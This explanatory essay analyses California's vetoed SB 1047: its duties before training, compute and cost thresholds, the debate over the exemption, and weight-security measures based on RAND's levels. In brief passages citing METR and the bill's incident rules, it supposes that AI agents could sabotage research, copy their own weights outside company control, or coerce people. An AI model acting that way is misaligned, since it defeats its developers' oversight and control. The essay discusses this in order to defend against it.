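# Duties before training in California's SB 1047, and what became of them

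## What SB 1047 was and what it asked for before training

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to meet several duties before they started training a model. The main ones were to protect it with cybersecurity measures, to be able to shut it down completely, and to have a written protocol for testing it and managing its dangers. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so none of these duties took effect. A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a law on the same subject.

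The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In September 2023 he had introduced an outline bill, SB 294, which he later said he published early to gather feedback (*An Open Letter to the AI Community*, 2024). It would have had AI companies test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Bills in California often have outside sponsors, groups that promote a bill and help to shape it. His office named three for SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the advocacy group Economic Security California.

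The bill's passage took less than eight months, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024):

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passed it, 32–1.
- 28 August: the Assembly passed an amended version, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments, 30–9.
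- 9 September: the bill went to the governor.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoed it.

The counts above are the recorded ones; Wiener's office announced the August votes as 49–15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

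Legislators amended the text ten times between March and August, and much of the commentary describes drafts they had already replaced. The enrolled bill, the version that reached the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

### How a large model is made, and what can go wrong before release

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is noise. During a training run, a program repeatedly gives the model pieces of text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights a little. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The program periodically saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the run. A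 late checkpoint is already a working model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it, whether or not the developer considers the model finished.

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on additional data so that, for instance, it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. They also test it, and their own staff may start to use it, often for writing software. They release the model only after this, either by selling access to it while keeping it on their own machines or by publishing the weights for others to download. Few of the people drafting AI laws knew this process well, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an explainer from the research company Answer.AI. The explainer used SB 1047 as its case study on the ground that the bill's actual effect was very different from what Wiener appeared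 to intend.

A capable model can therefore exist for some time before the public hears of it, and three things can go wrong in that period.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains the whole model at once, and the developer cannot take it back. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office quoted Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, who warned that an adversary's theft of a powerful system from a leading laboratory "would impose considerable risks on us all".

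The other two dangers come from what the model itself does, either while the developer uses it internally or during training and testing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay published in January 2025, after the veto. AI agents working inside a company could sabotage further AI research, copy their own weights to machines outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and some of this could happen during training. Testing just before release is too late to catch any of it. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before deployment.

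The weight of the theft argument in 2024 was open to question because it concerned models that did not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the bill's initial threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. It thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then among the most capable models, could cause harm on the scale that the bill addressed. Still, the theft argument requires only that a model be worth stealing, even if the model itself never misbehaves.

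Supporters also gave a more general reason for acting early. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener told TechCrunch, in a remark that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that a legislature that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late. Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But a law that required only testing before release would also act before harm. Justifying duties before *training* requires the further claims that the danger begins before the developer releases the model, and that safeguards added during training can come too late. Security added halfway through a run does nothing about a checkpoint that someone copied the week before, and a shutdown procedure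 is of little use if staff have to invent it during the emergency.

### What counted as critical harm

The duties were concerned with a single class of outcome, which the bill called critical harm. The California Legislature defined it under four heads, each of which required that a large model, or a copy or modified version of one, cause the harm or "materially enable" it:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
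2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either conducted the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
3. A model that acts with limited human oversight brings about mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
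4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity to the first three.

The third category best fits a model misbehaving inside a laboratory, since it needs no malicious user. It was broadened over the summer. The June draft covered only conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony, while the final wording covered any listed crime committed with the required mental state, or the solicitation or abetting of one, so long as death, serious injury or loss of property followed. The definition as a whole was imprecise, because the bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and the fourth category left a court to decide which harms were comparable.

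The definition excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than such a model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to a slightly earlier version of the bill, gives the example of instructions for a biological weapon that anyone could find with a search engine. The second was harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. The third was harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. The summary explains that, in practice, judges would often ask whether the malicious actor could have done the same thing without the developer.

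The word "storage" matters before release because a developer that trained a model and kept it on a server, without ever offering it to anyone, had still stored it. If thieves took the weights and used them in an attack, this exclusion might not have removed the harm from the definition.

### The duties by stage

Section 22603, the core of the bill, set out duties in the order they would arise over a model's life. They applied to a "covered model", which at first meant one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million.

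| When | Provision | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training begins | 22603(a) | Carry out eight duties, listed below |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | 22603(b) | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests; take reasonable care over safeguards; take reasonable care that others can trace the model's actions back to it |
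| From that point on | 22603(c) | Refrain from such use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Every year | 22603(d)–(f) | Re-evaluate its safeguards; hire an independent auditor, from 2026; send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | 22603(g) | Report it to the Attorney General |
| Within 30 days of first such use or release | 22603(h) | Send the first statement of compliance |

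Not all the duties in the later rows depended on release. A developer had to submit the annual statement only while the model was in commercial or public use, or available for it, but the bill set no such condition for incident reports. Reportable incidents included theft of the weights and the "escape" of a model, so on the bill's plain wording, the theft of an unreleased model's weights would have started the 72-hour reporting period.

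The eight paragraphs of 22603(a) required the developer to:

1. protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, with reasonable cybersecurity measures;
2. have the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
3. put in place a written safety and security protocol, covering among other things how it would test the model for critical harm;
4. make sure that its staff follow the protocol as written, and name senior people to answer for this;
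5. keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model is available, plus five years;
6. review the protocol every year;
7. publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and show the Attorney General the full text on request;
8. take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

Some of these duties fit awkwardly with the words "before beginning to initially train", since nobody can complete an annual review or five years of record-keeping before training starts. The section-by-section summary describes the list as applying "prior to and during training". That is surely the sensible reading, and it means the developer had to set these things up first and then keep them going. The summary places the last item, the catch-all, among the duties before release, but the enrolled bill places it among the duties before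 training, so it applied earlier in a model's development.

Other parts of the bill, outside this sequence, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, protected employees who reported dangers, set up a Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### What a developer could do without asking

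None of the listed duties required the state's permission. A developer that had met its duties under 22603(a) could start training the same day. The Attorney General would have received a redacted protocol, but the bill gave neither that office nor the new board any power to approve or reject it in advance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, told the governor and the leaders of both houses in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that it contained no licensing regime and did not make companies seek an agency's permission before training. The Assembly privacy committee had made the same point in June, in an analysis that complained of the "misconception" surrounding the bill and added that it did not ban models above any given size.

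The only outright prohibition, in 22603(c), also exempted training. It forbade a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or to use it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. A developer whose model began to look dangerous partway through training could have continued to train and test it without breaking this rule. There is a good reason for the exemption, since developers find out whether a model is dangerous largely by running it, and a ban without the exemption would have outlawed tests on the models that most needed them.

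The exemption covered only use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation of the model in question, and the bill did not define "reasonable" here. On the plain wording, a company that used an unreleased model to write its software or help build the next model would not have been exempt, and would first have had to make the assessment in 22603(b). The June draft was looser on this point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, it banned only commercial or public use.

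The bill addressed different pre-release dangers in different provisions. The assessment and prohibition in 22603(b) and (c) covered internal use. They could do little about theft, which could happen before the developer's assessment, and they did not apply to a model that acted harmfully during its own training or testing. For both of these dangers, the bill relied mostly on the duties before training in 22603(a), which were therefore the main protection during a training run.

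The duties before training may have required more than the exemption suggests. The written protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care "to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer produces a model by training it. Read together, the provisions allowed a developer to keep training and testing a model that had turned out to be dangerous, but if the developer's carelessness had made it dangerous, the developer could have been in breach before releasing anything.

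## Deciding, before training, whether a model is covered

If a duty applies before training, the developer must be able to tell by then whether the model is covered. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can examine what it does, but the developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use and what that would cost. The bill's definition of a covered model was based on those two quantities.

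### The two thresholds

Under the California Legislature's enrolled bill, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated this cost from the average market price of cloud computing (computing power rented from a provider) at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount still had to use the market price, and salaries and data did not count.

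If a run takes N operations, each chip performs s operations per second, and an hour on one chip costs p dollars, then

cost = p × N / (3,600 × s)

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost about $139 million. At that price, any larger run is covered. But if the rental price is below about $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million and falls outside the bill, although it produces the same model.

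Estimates from 2024 fell on both sides of the bill's $100 million threshold. The blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cited rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. The choice of which chips to average over could therefore have decided whether the bill applied, and on that point the bill required only that the developer's assessment be reasonable.

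Falling prices also move the threshold. At $1 an hour, in the example above, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 cents it buys twice that. Once the price drops below $1.44, the 10^26 figure no longer matters, and the threshold is however many operations $100 million will buy. thezvi, who supported the bill, expected this to happen before the end of 2024 and complained that a law designed to tighten over time would now loosen. He did not think the practical loss was large, since the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. He also saw an advantage, because nobody could now claim that the bill burdened academics or small firms.

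### When a run grows past its plan

Developers sometimes train a model for longer than they planned. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour this costs $125 million, but it stays under the operations threshold, so the company starts without a written protocol or the other safeguards. Late in the run the model is still improving, and the company extends the run by a fifth, to 1.08 × 10^26 operations and $150 million. The model is now covered, and the company should have met the duties before training began.

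The bill had no rule for this case. The phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer" applied to the cost, not to the number of operations, so a company that had honestly forecast the number had no clear protection. A court might have accepted that the company had not set out to train a covered model, or it might have treated the extension as the start of training one, but the bill's text did not clearly support either reading.

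Earlier drafts had a rule for a related mistake. A developer that wrongly but in good faith certified a model as harmless counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties. Legislators later deleted the exemption containing that rule and did not replace it. It therefore made sense for a company planning a run near the threshold to comply from the start or keep the run safely below it. That was a small burden for a company spending $125 million, but it meant that in practice the bill also affected runs somewhat below 10^26 operations.

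### Fine-tuning, and who counts as the developer

A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On the same assumptions as before, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have made a difference only if prices fell below 48 cents an hour. The bill treated fine-tuning on this scale as a form of "initial training", so all the duties before training applied before the fine-tuning began.

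The developer was whoever trained the model in either of these two ways. Owning, downloading or running a covered model did not make anyone its developer, and the definition of a "person" left out government bodies. Earlier drafts defined a developer more loosely, as someone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but excluded several groups, including computing clusters. The Assembly privacy committee wondered whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, use it only to train its next model, and so escape the definition. The committee's amendments in June 2024 tied the term to training.

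The $10 million figure came later, in August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it was meant to protect people who build on open models. He explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer and had no obligations. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, because an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release. He expected ordinary common-law rules to stop people from splitting one large run to stay under the limit.

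For smaller amounts of fine-tuning, the idea was that the original developer stayed responsible, and the bill did this by calling the modified copy a "covered model derivative". Here the drafting went wrong. In the June text, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative whatever the fine-tuning cost. The final text added the condition that the cost must *exceed* $10 million. Read literally, the definitions gave these results:

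| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Costs $10 million or less | Costs more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative | Derivative; the original developer stays responsible |
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative | New covered model; whoever fine-tuned it is the developer |

The top left cell is the problem because it contains nearly all fine-tuning. If a developer had spent $5 million fine-tuning its own model to follow instructions, the version it sold to the public would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. If someone else had spent $5,000 removing the safeguards from a published model, that copy would not have been a derivative either, so the original developer's duty to guard against dangerous derivatives would not have applied to it.

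This was almost certainly a mistake. Calvin presented the $10 million figure as relief for people who fine-tune models, and nobody seems to have wanted it to relieve the companies that developed the original models. A court could have corrected the mistake in several ways. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model has still had more than 10^26 operations of training in total, so it arguably remains a covered model. A copy combined with other software was a derivative under a separate heading, which had no cost condition. And the bill required courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. Still, a developer would have had an arguable case.

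### Who could change the numbers

The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the computing thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models that experts had identified as likely to cause critical harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. The new Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. If the agency failed to act, the original figures stayed in force. The dollar thresholds of $100 million and $10 million were to be adjusted for inflation each year, but only the legislature could change them in any other way.

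This arrangement gave the agency much more room to narrow the bill than to widen it. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the operations threshold below that would not have covered any more models. At $1 an hour, lowering it at all would have had no effect. The Assembly privacy committee knew this and offered the fixed dollar figure as reassurance to anyone who feared that officials would extend the bill to small companies. It conceded that the legislature might have to step in if runs of 10^26 operations became cheap and proved dangerous.

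### The exemption for models judged harmless in advance

In the bill's first drafts, whether a model was covered depended on its size and on the developer's prediction of whether it would be dangerous. Under the March 2024 version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to help someone cause one of the bill's listed catastrophic harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what others might do to the model later. It then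 certified its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. A developer that could not make it had to put the safeguards in place, and it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training, the developer could test the model and try again to make the determination.

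The California Legislature's print of 16 April renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could choose whether to seek the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called this "a distinction without a difference" in a letter published by the SIIA (2024), one of the signatories. It was largely right, because the standard was word for word the same and the duties of a developer that did not qualify were also unchanged.

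The California Legislature's 5 June print of the bill changed the standard. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. A new clause added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The new standard left room for some doubt, whereas excluding a possibility, even reasonably, means ruling it out.

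Under the drafts, a developer could give this assurance before its model existed by comparing it with an existing one. The developer could claim the exemption if its model would do worse on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than a model already known to be harmless, and be no more capable in general. thezvi defended the exemption on the grounds that companies behind the frontier could point to a stronger model that had turned out to be safe. This seems workable, although developers still had to forecast how the new model would score. The June amendments also made the exemption technically faulty, because it relied on benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model and the amendments had deleted the only part of that definition that mentioned benchmarks.

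### The catch-22 objection

Opponents attacked this part of the bill from the start. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, began its description of the bill with the determination before training and said the bill was full of "confusing and infeasible requirements". In June the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter whose signatories complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. The complaint was overstated, since no version of the bill required a guarantee and the exemption had been optional since April.

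The Chamber had a better argument, which the Assembly privacy committee quoted at length. Developers can't find out whether a model has hazardous capabilities without testing it, and they can't test it until they have trained it, but the bill required an answer before training. The Chamber concluded that developers were in "a perpetual catch-22" that would stop them from training frontier models at all.

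The conclusion does not follow. A developer that could not claim the exemption faced more burdensome duties but could still train, provided that it first put the safeguards in place and did not judge the remaining risk unreasonable. The Chamber's coalition had described this route a month earlier, in the letter that the SIIA published, when it complained that developers without an exemption would face the full list of duties.

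The argument's premise is harder to dismiss, because the exemption did require developers to judge an untrained model's abilities, and at the frontier they had no stronger, harmless model to compare it with. The duty to refrain from training, which was not optional, required much the same judgement. A developer with no idea what its next model would be able to do could not easily say whether the risk was unreasonable.

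The privacy committee accepted the premise. In its analysis for the hearing on 18 June, it said that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". It also argued that if the bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, exempting some of them entirely made little sense. The committee's amendments removed both the exemption and the duty to refrain from training. The amended text appeared two days later, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

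This mostly answered the objection. After June, no developer had to certify anything about what an untrained model could do. It had to know only how large the training run would be and what it would cost, which were largely under its control. Part of the problem remained until August, because the protocol still had to identify, before training, the specific tests that would show the model to be safe. Calvin reported that the August amendments moved the record of specific tests to the period before release, on the ground that testing proceeds by trial and error and a developer may be unable to specify the tests in advance. The final bill required the protocol to set out a testing procedure, which a developer can write for a model it has not yet built.

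The removal would, however, have burdened developers of large, harmless models. Under the earlier drafts, a company training a very large model to forecast the weather might have certified it as exempt. Under the enrolled bill, the same company would have needed a shutdown capability, a protocol and the other required safeguards, however remote the danger. The removal also left only the thresholds to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

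### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, and the bill's defenders did not really deny this. Its great advantage is that a developer can know it before training. The SIIA letter called the definition both too broad and too narrow, since a small model built for malicious purposes may be far more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. Newsom also objected to selecting models by size. Other opponents wanted to abandon the approach. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) argued that the state should regulate misuse and leave the development of models alone. However, a rule about misuse gives a company no reason to protect a half-trained model from theft until someone has misused one.

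Early drafts tried to correct for the weakness of the measure by also covering any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Developers need less computing to reach the same ability as training methods improve, so a standard fixed at the 2024 level would have covered smaller and cheaper models every year. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in April that the words "in 2024" had stayed in by accident and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them, which would have let the standard rise with the state of the art. The words were still there in mid-April. The June amendments replaced the entire performance test with the $100 million condition.

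Deleting the "similar or greater performance" test made the bill easier to apply but worse at identifying dangerous models. The Chamber's coalition had fairly complained that nobody could tell what the phrase meant in practice, and it is even harder to apply before training. But without the test, a developer that found a way to get the same abilities with a tenth of the computing would have fallen outside the bill's scope, even though its model was no safer. The Assembly privacy committee anticipated this problem. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and it noted that the European Union had set its comparable threshold at that level. It also recognized the opposite risk, suggesting that in five years models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless and hardly worth testing, when other models would be a thousand times larger.

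Reinforcement learning creates another problem for the compute threshold. In this method a program sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights towards whatever worked. When developers do this to their own models it is part of training, so on the plain wording the operations count towards the 10^26. (The bill's separate rule on fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered.) A run of 8 × 10^25 operations followed by 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore have produced a covered model, but the total would have passed 10^26 only during the reinforcement learning, long after the duties fell due. A count of operations also doesn't measure what they achieved. If a modest amount of reinforcement learning makes a model much better at, say, breaking into computer systems, the total barely rises. Nor does the count include any ability a finished model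 gains from better tools or more time to work on each answer, because neither involves training.

The committee had its most serious doubts about fine-tuning. Responsibility passed to a new developer only after fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, so the original developer remained responsible for anything others did to its model with less. The committee compared this threshold with figures for GPT-4. Leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, whereas the threshold was 30% of the computing used to train a model at 10^26 operations. The committee was not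 sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under every amount of fine-tuning below the threshold.

The figures prove less than they seem to, because a hundred examples may be enough to change a model's tone or stop it refusing requests without teaching it any new chemistry. But if the dangerous knowledge is already in the model and only refusals keep it from users, an attacker needs very little fine-tuning. From 2027, the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, but this would have been of limited help because fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million would never have made anyone a developer.

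## Cybersecurity protections before training

The first of the eight duties in section 22603(a) required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe modifications after training. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from very capable attackers.

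### What the sentence covered

Administrative protections are rules for people, such as who may access the weights and who must approve that access. Technical protections include encryption and software that watches for unusual activity. Physical protections include locks, guards and searches for hidden devices. US rules on health records and customers' financial data use the same three categories, so company lawyers would have recognised them. Because the bill required all three, a company could not comply by buying good security software if it then let any employee copy the weights.

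"Unauthorized access" includes stealing the weights, but also using an unreleased model through a contractor's login, even if no file leaves the company. "Misuse" seems to add abuse by people who have permission to use the model. But a cybersecurity duty is an odd way to deal with customers who ask a released model for dangerous help, and the safeguards required before release dealt with them more directly.

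The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to what the model can do, including fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, or building it into other software. Developers do all of these things on purpose, so which modifications they had to guard against depended on the word "unsafe", which the bill did not define. The clearest case is an intruder or employee who removes the refusals from a copy of the model on the company's own machines. Tampering during training, such as by slipping harmful text into the training data, is not obviously "post-training", although an outsider would first have needed unauthorised access to do it.

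The duty applied to the covered model and to derivatives "controlled by the developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not apply to a copy that a stranger had downloaded from a public release. Publishing the weights did not breach the duty either, because the developer had authorised the access. The bill did not define control, so it was somewhat unclear whether the duty applied to copies on a business partner's servers.

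The duty covered models but not the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole those techniques could save years of work, but this paragraph of the bill would not have required developers to prevent the theft.

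The sentence ends with "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Security specialists use the first term for skilled and patient attackers, often working for a state. The bill defined one as an adversary with the expertise and resources to combine several routes of attack, including hacking, physical entry and deception. It usually aims to establish itself inside an organisation's systems and take information or disrupt the work, either immediately or later. The California Legislature had already included this definition in an early print of the bill.

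### Why security had to come first

The weights are worthless to a thief when training starts, but they gain value quickly. In the earlier example of a $139 million run, a checkpoint saved nine-tenths of the way through represents about $125 million of computing. Its theft may also be more dangerous than theft of the finished model, because it has most of the same ability and usually has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

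The standard work on this problem in 2024 was *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts. It listed training first among the five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. It also explained why stealing a model saves so much money. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who already has a model's weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

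Strong security also takes a long time to build. RAND warned that some of the strictest measures could take years and that others might change how companies set up their data centres. A company cannot easily redesign a data centre while a training run is using its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need the highest levels of protection to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now.

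A rule that applied only at release would not cover models that developers never release. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had a model it did not plan to release. Someone could still steal that model's weights.

### RAND's five levels

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill prescribed no particular controls, and adds that developers were to consider guidance from the state's Government Operations Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable bodies. RAND's study offered the most detailed public benchmark when the legislature was debating the bill. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures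 of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
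| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, except for models in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-in, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. One example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. An attacker needs only one way in, so strong protection in one area does not make up for weakness in another. This supports the bill's requirement for administrative and physical protections as well as technical ones.

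RAND called its security levels neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it considered only theft and copying of model weights. A company could therefore reach a high level and still do too little about misuse or unsafe modification, which the bill also covered.

A sensible plan for a developer about to start a covered run would have been roughly SL3, with work already under way on the slower parts of SL4. The developer would have decided in advance where to store checkpoints, encrypted them, reduced the number of people who could reach them, and required a second person to approve each access request. Before the run began, when there were no weights to steal yet, it would have hired outside specialists to try to break in. It would also have limited how quickly data could leave the computers that held the weights.

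This last measure works because the files are large. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At one megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the company a far better chance of noticing the transfer. The limit works the same way whether the sender is a hacker, an employee or the model itself.

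### The level developers reached in 2025 and 2026

The fullest public account from a developer is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a standard in the company's own safety policy, and its numbering is separate from RAND's. Anthropic described a programme of more than 100 new security controls, including:

- limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems holding the weights, which it called preliminary;
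- a physical security key, a written reason and a second person's approval for any employee who needed access to the weights, with permission that expires automatically;
- software that lets only approved programs run on company devices;
- extra review of changes to code connected with weights and security.

About 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that its standard anticipated. The company also required partners that host its models to use equivalent controls, which is one practical way to protect copies on other companies' servers, an issue the bill left uncertain.

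Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic announced this at the launch, but some controls may have been in place earlier. SB 1047 would have required suitable protection before a developer began training any covered model.

The standard covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It expressly excluded state attackers who target the company specifically, other attackers of similar ability, and employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an essay on the AI Lab Watch blog, criticised the exception for insiders because many employees probably fell within it, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains that employee's access. According to the essay, Anthropic added the exception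 at the last minute, presumably because it could not otherwise have met its own standard. The point about hacked employees is sound, but the essay offers no direct evidence of Anthropic's motive.

It found OpenAI's "High" security standard too vague to place with confidence, but thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model could do, and stressed that these were only recommendations. None of the policies promised SL5, although Anthropic said a later standard would protect against theft by states.

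There is little evidence about companies' actual security practices, because they keep the details secret. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and said that none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on another. Anthropic enforced its data limits in the network, while SL4 requires them to be enforced in hardware.

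The same essay listed several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March the company accidentally revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, through a misconfigured website system, and later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, a group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and they don't show that the weights were poorly protected. But the April breach would have been unauthorised access as the bill used the term.

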